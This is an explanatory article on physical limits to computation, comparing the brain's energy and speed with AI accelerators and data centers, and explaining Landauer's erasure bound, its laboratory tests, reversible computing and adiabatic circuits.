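# Physical limits on computation, and whether enhanced human brains could keep pace with AI

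## What is being compared: brains, computers and physical limits

Computation is a physical process. A chip that multiplies two numbers and a brain that recognizes a face both take time, occupy space, use energy and give off heat, and physics limits how far each of these can be reduced. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, established one such limit by showing that erasing information always releases some heat. Researchers have since derived other limits, which bear on how far artificial intelligence can surpass the people who build it.

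*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) compares the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with the megawatt-hours used to train a large AI model. The brain's anatomy has hardly changed in recorded history, while computers improve every year and can draw as much power as their owners can supply. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, the largest AI data center in November 2026 had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, enough to power about 52 million brains. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These data center figures are estimates of capacity, and a data center does not always run at full load.

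The questions are whether physical limits will stop computers from improving and, if not, whether people can raise their own abilities fast enough to keep up. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, point out that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use. But a less efficient machine can still outperform a brain, because it is not limited to the 20 watts a brain uses.

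### Units and growth

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight bits can tell apart 2^8, or 256, different values.

A FLOP (floating point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers written in a form like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.1 × 10^2 by 2.0 × 10^3 is one FLOP. Someone who does one such calculation on paper every ten seconds works at 0.1 FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

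A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one meter. A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or about 410 kilocalories, the energy in a modest meal. Dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its watts gives FLOP/J, the number of arithmetic operations it performs per joule. For example, a machine that performs 1,000 FLOP/s on 20 watts has an efficiency of 50 FLOP/J.

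An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 20 megawatts is six orders of magnitude more than 20 watts. Many of the numbers in this field, especially those about the brain, are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, capacity grows tenfold in just under two years.

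Such exponential trends end, but the growth that people care about can continue. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, told engineers in 2003 that "no exponential is forever," a remark quoted at the start of *Is AI the over-hyped bubble that is about to burst?*, an article from the IET, a British engineering society. The speed at which processors step through their work stalled almost at once. Markov (2014) recalls in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that Intel dropped a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it produced too much heat for its area, and that processors reached only 3 or 4 gigahertz in practice when the industry had forecast 10. Computing power kept growing because manufacturers put several processors on one chip and ran them in parallel.

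### The brain

The brain contains about 10^11 neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. This estimate is close enough for comparisons that span many orders of magnitude. The most commonly cited figure, 86 billion, is less reliable than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 count of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71, and calculated that such a small sample only places the male average between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains by the same technique gave an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference.

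How neurons signal is better established. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) sets out the standard account. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons raise or lower it. When the voltage crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage jumps briefly, which is called a spike. The spike travels down the axon, a long thin fiber, to its branching ends, where it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the next cell's voltage. This junction is called a synapse, and its weight is the expected size of the shift from one spike. Weights change with use, and much of learning consists of such changes.

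Each neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 in all. Each synapse stores little information. One estimate that Carlsmith collected is a minimum of 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, and others are as low as one bit or less.

Neurons are also slow, and most of them are quiet most of the time. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He concludes from the number of synapses and the spike rate that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, though he stresses how unsettled the science is.

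The energy budget is tight because the brain already uses roughly 20% of the body's resting energy with 2% of its mass, according to the review *Neuroscience of Behavior*. Most of that energy maintains the electrical and chemical differences that make spikes possible, whether or not the person is doing anything.

White matter, the tissue whose axons connect brain regions, makes up about half of the brain's volume. *White Matter Plasticity in the Adult Brain* puts the total length of axons with a fatty insulating sheath at about 160,000 kilometers, four times the distance around the Earth. The longest single fibers, which run from the brain down the spinal cord, reach one meter. Thicker axons with thicker sheaths carry spikes faster, but according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, they take up more room and use far more energy, even when they carry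 no signal. A brain with faster connections throughout would have to be larger, use more energy or be less densely connected.

### The accelerator

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI systems. The 2026 Rubin model from NVIDIA, the leading maker, has 336 billion transistors, which are electrical switches. A few transistors form a logic gate, which combines bits by a simple rule, and many gates together carry out a FLOP. Comparing transistors one for one with neurons or synapses makes little sense, because a synapse both stores a value and applies it, while a single transistor does much less.

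A clock, a regular electrical pulse, keeps a processor's circuits in step. Markov reports that processor clocks run at 1 to 6 gigahertz, or billions of steps a second. The average neuron fires at most once a second, so the processor's clock is about a billion times faster. The brain makes up some of the difference by having all its synapses available at once.

The brain stores its weights at the synapses, where it uses them, whereas an accelerator keeps most of an AI model's weights in stacks of memory beside the processor and has to fetch them. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of this memory, about 2.3 × 10^12 bits. NVIDIA's description of the design gives a transfer rate of up to 22 terabytes a second, though the company's specification table gives 19.2. Even at the higher rate, reading the full memory once takes 13 milliseconds. When a model is producing text, moving this data limits its speed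 more than the arithmetic does. A brain with a few bits per synapse would hold roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as one Rubin, but a data center closes that gap by using thousands of chips.

NVIDIA advertises Rubin's speed as 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but that figure is for very coarse 4-bit numbers. It lists 4 petaflops for 16-bit numbers and 0.033 petaflops for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. The chip's speed can therefore differ by a factor of 1,500, and any comparison with a brain depends on which precision is used. NVIDIA also states that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of these chips. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site, or as much power as 125 brains use.

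Wiring, which engineers call the interconnect, also limits the speed of chips. In the processors that Markov surveyed, it ran in as many as 16 layers above the transistors and caused most of the delay. At 5 gigahertz, a clock step lasts 200 picoseconds, and light travels six centimeters in that time. Signals in real wires are slower and cannot cross the chip in one step. Between 50 and 80% of all gates in high-performance chips did no computing and only boosted signals along the way. Thicker wires have less resistance and carry signals faster, but they take up more space, so designers have to trade speed against density. Axons have nearly the same tradeoff.

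### Three kinds of limit

People who argue about whether AI will "hit a wall" often have different walls in mind.

Physical limits, such as the speed of light and the Landauer bound on the heat released by erasing information, apply to every possible machine. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived the most extreme of these limits from the constants of nature, but cautioned that nothing guarantees anyone will ever reach them. Such limits are usually far beyond current technology. Markov notes that bounds of this sort would have allowed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a given area of chip, to continue for another 150 or even 600 years, while the industry consensus when he wrote was 10 to 20 years.

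A technological limit applies to one way of building things, and a different technology has a different limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu) estimates that the present kind of silicon chip can become 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient before it reaches its limit.

Technological limits also give way more often than expected, as an example from Markov shows. Manufacturers print circuits by shining laser light through a patterned mask, and diffraction limits how small a spot a lens can form. For their 193-nanometer lasers and the best lenses, the formula gives a limit of about 69 nanometers, so features of 65 nanometers should have been out of reach. Engineers went on to make chips of the 22-nanometer generation with the same lasers, partly by distorting the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The law of optics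 still held, but the assumption that a mask must look like the circuit it prints was wrong.

The brain has technological limits too. Lennie's ceiling on firing rates depends on how much energy each spike uses in living tissue and how much energy the body can supply, and some other material might do the same work with less energy. But while engineers can replace a chip design with a better one, a person who wants to think faster has to start from the brain they have.

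Money, electricity and time also impose practical limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Power can take longer to arrange. An older Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated that a company willing to pay for new power stations would have to plan three to five years ahead, and it identified chip packaging and fast memory supply as the bottlenecks in chip production. Practical limits also constrain human enhancement, probably more severely. A medical trial takes years, and a child whose parents selected its genes takes about two decades to grow up.

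A physical limit on computation may be many orders of magnitude away, so its existence does not show that AI progress will stop soon. But progress may not continue even if the limit is remote. According to Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a great deal of room is left, but diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do.

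### What it would mean to keep pace

"Keeping pace with AI" can mean at least three things.

One is individual parity, where a single enhanced person can do whatever a single AI system can do, equally well. Carlsmith offers a usable standard, although he applies it to machines catching up with brains. He counts only whether the right outputs follow from given inputs within a set time, regardless of whether the performer is conscious or works in a brain-like way. His examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. Because the standard includes time, a person who needs a week for what a system finishes in a minute has not kept pace, even if the work is equally good.

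Another standard is equal total output, which compares everything people accomplish with everything AI systems accomplish. Total output depends on the number of minds as much as on their ability. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 160 gigawatts, about 150 times the power capacity of the largest AI data center, so humanity starts with a large amount of brain tissue. But that amount grows slowly, and each person has to learn from the beginning, whereas a company that has trained one capable AI system can copy it onto every chip it owns.

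The last is oversight, meaning that people can still understand what AI systems are doing and direct them. Overseers do not have to be as capable as the systems, just as patients can direct surgeons whose work they could never do, so long as they can judge the advice and refuse the operation. But oversight requires that checking be easier than doing, and that decisions come slowly enough for someone to check them. Greater intelligence in the overseers would help more with checking than with the speed of decisions.

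The answer may differ for each of the three. An implant or drug that made one person the equal of the best AI system would achieve individual parity but barely affect total output, since the system's owner could run more copies, up to the limit of the available chips. People who had fallen behind in both individual ability and total output might still be in charge, if they could reliably tell good work from bad.

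## The heat released by erasing information

### One particle in a box

A box at a constant temperature T that contains a single gas particle can store one bit, with the particle in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1. Resetting the bit to 0 means ensuring the particle ends up on the left, whichever side it started on. The procedure has to work without knowledge of the starting side, because a computer clears its memory with the same steps whatever the memory holds.

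Landauer's argument of 1961 rests on entropy, which measures how many arrangements a system could be in. If W arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Suppose that each half of the box offers the particle N arrangements. Before the reset there are 2N possibilities and afterwards there are N, so the entropy of the box falls by

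k ln 2N − k ln N = k ln 2.

By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall on average, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. It follows that Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The same result follows from mechanics. A piston pushed slowly in from the right can confine the particle to the left half of the box. The particle's collisions exert an average pressure of kT/V on the piston when the volume is V, and adding up the work as the volume halves gives kT ln 2. The particle's energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of that work leaves the box as heat.

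kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, and 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at 310 kelvins, body temperature. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at room temperature and 3.4 × 10^20 at body temperature, whether in a chip or a brain.

### Counting the information lost

An operation is logically irreversible if its inputs cannot be recovered from its outputs. Erasing a bit is the simplest example, but most ordinary logic is irreversible too. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

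Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, give the general rule. The least heat is kT ln 2 multiplied by the drop in Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

Q ≥ kT ln 2 × (H before − H after), where H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

and the sum runs over the possible states, each with probability p. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an H of 1, and a bit whose value is certain has an H of 0.

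A circuit that replaces two random one-bit numbers with their sum loses half a bit of information on average. The inputs 0+0, 0+1, 1+0 and 1+1 are equally likely, so they carry two bits. The sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so it carries 1.5 bits. All of the loss comes from the sum 1, which both 0+1 and 1+0 produce. The circuit must therefore release an average of at least half of kT ln 2 as heat.

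For large n, two n-bit inputs carry 2n bits and their sum carries about n + 0.72, so keeping only the sum loses about n − 0.72 bits. For two 32-bit numbers, the loss is 31.3 bits, which releases at least 9.0 × 10^-20 joules of heat at room temperature. If the circuit also kept one of the inputs, subtraction would recover the other, and the minimum heat would be zero.

### Operations with no minimum

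The bound applies only to operations that lose information. Copying a bit into blank memory turns the pair (x, 0) into (x, x). The original pair can be recovered from the result, so copying has no minimum heat. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) credits this point to Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, who showed in 1982 that a device can in principle acquire and store information reversibly. The memory must be blank because copying over unknown old data erases that data.

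Moving a bit or flipping it with a NOT gate has no minimum heat release. Gaudenzi, Burzurí and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage*, explain that such an operation changes the bit's state but not the number of possible states. Setting a bit to 0 when it is already certain to be 0 also releases no heat, since nothing has to be done.

The energy that holds a bit in place is distinct from the energy lost in using it. A stored bit needs an energy barrier many times higher than kT, or thermal noise will soon flip it, but a careful design can recover most of that energy. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved electric charge gently across a resistor without erasing any known information and lost much less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a loss of 0.01 kT in a reversible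 operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT. Reversible computing is the attempt to build whole machines from such steps.

### Laboratory tests

No one tested the principle directly for half a century, because no thermometer can measure 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Physicists instead calculated heat and work from the path of a particle moving under known forces.

A group in Lyon published the first such test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The group put a glass bead two micrometers wide in water and switched a laser beam 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometer apart. The bead settled at one point or the other, as if in one of two wells, and its position represented one bit. To erase the bit, they temporarily dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about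 2 kT, and moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead to the left. They repeated each version of the cycle a few hundred times. Slower cycles released less heat, and a curve fitted to the results gave an estimate of 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow cycle, compared with the predicted 0.693 kT.

That average leaves out the runs in which the bead ended on the wrong side. It also assumes, on theoretical grounds, that lowering and raising the barrier releases no net heat. An unreliable reset destroys less information, and when it succeeds with probability p the minimum is only

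kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

In one 40-second version of the cycle, about 80% of runs succeeded. The formula gives a minimum heat of 0.19 kT for that case, and the measured average over all runs was 0.26 kT.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometers wide, and a computer set voltages that pushed the particle just as a pair of wells would have. The researchers could therefore choose any shape of well, and they set the barrier at 13 kT, too high for the particle to cross by chance. The work, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control run, they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the wells, so the particle ended up on a random side and no information was lost. That took 0.05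 ± 0.03 kT. Nearly all the work of erasure therefore came from merging two possibilities into one rather than from moving the barrier.

Some individual cycles took less work than kT ln 2, and in a few the work was negative, because thermal motion happened to push the particle the right way. The bound holds only for the average. These figures exclude the energy used by the laser, camera and computer, which was vastly greater than the work done on the particle.

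Tests on magnets came closer to real computer memory. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2014) used arrays of magnets less than 100 nanometers across, each of which stored a bit in the direction of its magnetization. One magnetic field lowered the barrier between the two directions, and another pushed the magnets into the chosen one. Erasure released (6.09 ± 1.43) × 10^-21 joules per bit at 300 kelvins, about twice the bound, and (4.2 ± 0.9) × 10^-21 joules in a second set of runs. The researchers attributed most of the excess to magnets slightly out of line with the fields. These measurements are consistent with the principle but too imprecise to confirm the factor of ln 2.

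Gaudenzi and colleagues erased information in a crystal of magnetic molecules at 1 kelvin, where each molecule's magnetization could cross the barrier by quantum tunneling instead of climbing over it. Erasing took (1.18 ± 0.33) × 10^-23 joules of work per molecule, compared with a bound of 0.96 × 10^-23 joules at that temperature. Extrapolating from measurements in weaker fields, they estimated that the molecules settle in 196 nanoseconds, whereas the beads needed many seconds. So erasing near the bound does not have to be slow by everyday standards.

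Other experiments extended the principle to quantum systems. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (Yan, Xiong and Rehan, 2018) confirmed a quantum version with a single trapped ion. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that separated two linked clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms and tracked the flow of energy and entropy between one part of the system and the rest. The results matched the theory, but the experiment tested a broader relation between entropy and energy and did not erase a bit.

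### What speed and accuracy cost

In all the trap experiments, faster erasure took more work because of friction. Drag on a bead in water is proportional to its speed, so moving the bead the same distance in half the time doubles both the drag and the wasted work.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work W that can fully erase such a bit in a time τ:

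ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ).

Here Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position, roughly the square of the distance from the middle of the trap to either well, and D measures how quickly the particle diffuses. The excess over ln 2 shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. In the early experiments, the excess was 5.7 times the minimum in the Lyon experiment and 3.1 times the minimum in the feedback trap. Smaller devices can erase faster. If the particle has a thousandth of the distance to cross and D stays the same, erasure can be a million times faster for the same excess.

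A bit need not be a particle in water, and Zhen, Egloff and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time*, derived a limit that covers a wide range of hardware:

extra work / kT ≥ D_ε + (1 − 2ε)²/(μτ).

Here ε is the probability that the reset fails, μ is the average rate at which contact with the surroundings brings the bit toward equilibrium, and D_ε measures how far the bit is from equilibrium at the end. For a nearly perfect reset, D_ε vanishes and the extra work is at least kT/(μτ). If a bit settles at a rate of 10^12 per second, a reset in one nanosecond needs at least 0.001 kT of extra work, which is negligible. The extra work becomes substantial only when the reset takes about as long as the bit needs to settle, or less.

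Accuracy can cost much more, depending on how the machine is driven. Riechers, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing*, studied controls that look the same played forwards or backwards, such as the square-wave clock signal in a microprocessor. Under such controls, the extra work is at least about

kT ln(1/ε)

for any input that does not return to its starting value when the operation is done twice. A NOT gate escapes this cost, since flipping a bit twice restores it. Resetting a 1 to 0 does not escape, because a second reset leaves the bit at 0. With one error in 10^15 operations, the penalty for resetting a 1 is about 35 kT, or 50 times the Landauer bound.

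A bit can be erased reliably with heat close to kT ln 2 if it is driven asymmetrically in time, so that the steps form a different sequence when run backwards. Jun and colleagues did this with their trap by lowering the barrier between the wells, tilting the wells, raising the barrier and only then removing the tilt.

Energy, time and accuracy also trade off in "thermodynamic computers," experimental machines that use thermal noise to calculate. The operator changes the forces on a physical system until its random fluctuations encode the answer, then averages many measurements of it. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, found that

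wasted work × total time × (1 − quality) ≥ C,

where C depends on the temperature, the friction and how far the system has to move from its starting state. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the total time spent on measuring. Measuring for longer makes the answer more accurate, but in a fixed total time it leaves less time to change the forces, and changing them faster wastes more work.

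### The charge of circularity

The derivation from the box assumed the second law. This matters because physicists have also used Landauer's principle to defend that law.

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a door. The demon would make one side of a container hotter without doing any work, which the second law forbids. In a simpler version with the one-particle box, a demon finds out which half the particle is in, slides a piston into the empty half and lets the particle push it back out, which turns kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. Léon Brillouin and others thought that finding out where the particle is must dissipate at least as much energy as the demon gains. Bennett argued instead that the demon can observe without dissipating energy but has to remember what it saw, and that clearing its memory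 for the next round releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in the late 1990s that this defense is either circular or unsupported. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, it fails by assumption, and considering its memory adds nothing to the argument. If the demon might not obey the second law, that law can't be used to derive the heat released by clearing its memory, and Landauer's principle needs another justification.

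In a 2003 reply, Bennett granted that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but argued that it is still worth stating because it explains where the demon's scheme fails and corrects the old belief that measurement must dissipate energy.

Earman and Norton are right that the principle cannot serve as independent proof of the second law, but their objection does little to weaken it as a limit on computers. If people could erase a memory for less than kT ln 2 on average, they could get more work out of a Maxwell's demon than they put in, and nobody has ever built such an engine. Norton has also argued that the steps in Bennett's reasoning that use almost no energy are impossible at the scale of molecules, where thermal fluctuations undo any process that has no extra energy to drive it forward. If so, real computers must use more energy than the bound, which remains a valid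 minimum.

### Costs that depend on the circuit and its inputs

Landauer could use only the physics of systems at or near equilibrium, but a running computer is far from equilibrium. Over the past few decades, physicists have developed stochastic thermodynamics, which covers systems far from equilibrium. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who works on this theory at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that kT ln 2 is correct only when the bit's two values are equally likely and its surroundings are at a single temperature.

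He also separates two ideas that people often confuse. An operation is logically irreversible if its input cannot be recovered, and thermodynamically irreversible if the energy spent on it cannot be. The slow piston in the box erases a bit, but drawing the piston back out just as slowly returns all of the work, at the price of making the bit random again. Condon and colleagues therefore subtract the drop in entropy from the heat released and call the remainder entropy production. In units of kT ln 2,

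entropy production = Q − (H before − H after).

This remainder is never negative on average, and it is the part that nobody can get back.

Some entropy production comes from dividing a computation into separate parts. Suppose two distant memories hold copies of the same random bit. Erasing one copy loses no information overall, because the other still exists. But a device with access to only one copy has to release the full kT ln 2 of heat to erase it, as it would for any unknown random bit. Every gate in a circuit has the same limitation, since it responds only to its own inputs and not to related bits elsewhere.

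The layout of a circuit therefore affects the minimum heat it releases. Condon and colleagues compared two ways of checking whether n random bits are all 1, using AND gates and then erasing everything except the answer. A tree combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It is fast, but its entropy production grows in proportion to n. A chain takes in one bit at a time and is much slower, but its entropy production stays below a fixed limit however large n is, because erasing a nearly certain bit releases very little heat. In the tree, half of the gates combine pairs of input bits, and each result has a 1 in 4 chance of being 1, which gives it an entropy of 0.81 bits. In the chain, the running result after ten inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being 1, which gives it an entropy of about 0.01 bits.

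To release this little heat, an engineer has to match each gate to the inputs it will receive. The best eraser for a bit that is 1 a quarter of the time releases 2 units of heat (one unit is kT ln 2) when it erases a 1 and 0.42 when it erases a 0, an average of 0.81. If the same eraser receives 1s and 0s equally often, it releases 1.21 units on average, whereas an eraser built for those inputs would release 1. Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky showed that this extra "mismatch cost" depends only on the actual inputs, the inputs that best suit the hardware and the function that the gate computes.

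A circuit can be efficient on one kind of data and wasteful on another, even when every gate is matched to its inputs. Condon and colleagues analyzed a standard sorting circuit with about n log² n gates. When it sorts n random bits, its entropy production grows only in proportion to n. When it sorts n different numbers in random order, its entropy production grows as n log² n, faster than the information lost, which is about n log n bits. Adding a preliminary circuit that puts most of the numbers in order reduces the total heat to about n log n.

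The low heat figures are based on the assumption that engineers could build any gate the second law permits and run it infinitely slowly. Condon and colleagues also proved that finding the best settings for every gate in an arbitrary circuit is intractable, although random sampling gives good approximations.

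## Computing without erasing: reversible machines

Landauer's bound applies only to lost information, so a computer that never lost any would have no minimum heat output. Landauer considered such a machine but, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), concluded that it would have to record every intermediate result, such as both numbers in every addition, and that the records would soon fill its memory. He gave up on the idea, but a younger colleague found a way around the problem a decade later. Engineers have since built small chips on the same principle that save some energy, though far less than the theory allows.

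### A gate that runs backwards

The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs and, unlike an AND gate, loses no information. It leaves the first two bits, a and b, unchanged and flips the third, c, only when a and b are both 1.

| Input a b c | Output a b c |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
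| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Each output appears exactly once, so the output always reveals the input, and using the gate twice restores the original bits.

If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b, and if it starts at 1, it ends as the opposite, known as NAND. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so Toffoli gates are too. But each Toffoli gate needs an extra bit with a known starting value and leaves its inputs behind. Landauer expected this leftover data to fill the memory.

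### Compute, copy, run backwards

Charles Bennett solved the problem in 1973. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares his method to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every sign that they were there.

Suppose a machine must check whether three bits x, y and z are all 1, and it has three blank bits s, t and r, set to 0.

1. It computes. One Toffoli gate puts x AND y into s, and another puts s AND z, which is the answer, into t.
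2. It copies t into r. Copying into a blank bit loses no information.
3. It runs backwards. Repeating the second gate returns t to 0, and repeating the first returns s to 0.

The machine now holds the three inputs and the answer, and its scratch memory is blank again although it has erased nothing.

This takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation, and the machine still has to hold every intermediate result until it has copied the answer. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use much less memory at the cost of more time. The machine divides the computation into segments and saves its complete state, a checkpoint, at the end of each. It clears old checkpoints by running segments backwards, and recomputes them if it needs them again. It can then divide each segment in the same way. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, give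 the formula. With k segments at each of h levels, a computation of k^h steps takes

(2k − 1)^h reversible steps and h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints.

A computation of 1,024 steps could use any of these schedules:

| Levels (h) | Segments per level (k) | Reversible steps | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| 5 | 4 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 59,049 | 11 |

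Going from one level to ten cuts the memory by a factor of 93 and makes the computation 29 times longer.

A machine with room for S checkpoints can complete at most 2^(S−1) steps and clear its intermediate checkpoints without erasing anything. With 11 checkpoints, that is 1,024 steps. For much longer computations, Thumann and Soloveichik proved that the best schedule repeats a reversible block and erases one checkpoint after each block. If the machine runs very slowly, the blocks can be as long as memory allows, which is 2^(S−2) steps, or 512 with 11 checkpoints. Limited memory therefore makes some heat unavoidable, but it can be a small fraction of the heat from erasing at every step.

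At practical speeds, reversible steps waste energy too, so erasing more often can save energy. Suppose erasing a checkpoint wastes as much energy as five reversible steps and the machine has room for eight checkpoints. Memory would allow blocks of 64 steps, but the most energy-efficient block is only 7 steps long. If erasing a checkpoint wastes less energy than one reversible step, the machine should never run backwards.

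### Charging slowly

Reversible logic saves energy only in circuits that waste little energy in other ways, and ordinary chips waste a great deal. In CMOS, the standard type of transistor circuit, a bit is a voltage on a wire. If the wire and the transistors attached to it have capacitance C, raising them to voltage V takes a charge of CV. A supply at a fixed voltage V uses energy CV² to deliver that charge. Half of this energy is stored on the wire, and the other half, ½CV², turns to heat in the transistor that connects the wire to the supply. When the bit returns to 0, the circuit drains the charge to ground, and the stored half turns to heat as well.

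The heat comes from the voltage difference between the supply and the wire. Adiabatic switching keeps that difference small by raising the supply voltage gradually, over a time T. The current is then CV/T, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²,

as long as T is much greater than RC. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply, which can reuse the energy.

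A wire with a capacitance of 5 × 10^-15 farads, charged to 1 volt through 2,000 ohms, has a time constant RC of 10 picoseconds. An ordinary circuit loses 2.5 × 10^-15 joules each time it charges the wire, almost 900,000 times kT ln 2 at room temperature. Ramping the voltage up over 100 picoseconds loses a fifth as much, and ramping it up over one nanosecond loses a fiftieth.

Slowing the ramp tenfold thus cuts the energy per operation tenfold. The circuit also performs a tenth as many operations per second, so its power use falls by a factor of 100. Ten such circuits together match the original output with a tenth of the power. Similarly, Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, says in a FirstPrinciples article that twice as many chips running at half the clock speed do the same work for half the power bill. This approach suits AI, which already divides its calculations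 among many processors.

Avoiding erasure matters even in circuits that use nearly a million times the Landauer bound, as Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS*. Charge can return to the supply only through a path of transistors that are switched on, and other bits control those transistors. If the circuit has already discarded those bits, it cannot open the path, and the charge drains to ground. Erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore dissipates about CV², the full switching energy, instead of kT ln 2.

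Slowing down helps only up to a point, because transistors leak current even when they are off. Thornton gives the energy lost per cycle as approximately

(RC/T) × CV² + a fixed loss + leakage power × T.

If the example circuit leaked a billionth of a watt, the best ramp would take about 7 nanoseconds, and any slower ramp would lose more energy. At 7 nanoseconds, ramping and leakage would together lose 1.4 × 10^-17 joules, not counting the fixed loss. That is about 180 times less than the ordinary circuit loses.

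### What test circuits have saved

In the most recently studied designs, fixed losses limit the energy savings to a factor of about five. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated one well-known type of adiabatic gate in a commercial manufacturing process. At best, it used about a fifth of the energy of ordinary CMOS. They found that every gate has two losses that slower ramps do not remove. The transistor that returns charge to the supply switches off when the voltage gets too low, which strands the remaining charge. Each gate also produces both an output and its opposite, and both wires start to charge before the gate settles, so the charge on one of them is wasted.

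A companion simulation in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) showed similar savings, with single gates using up to 3.83 times less energy and a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers using up to 5.3 times less.

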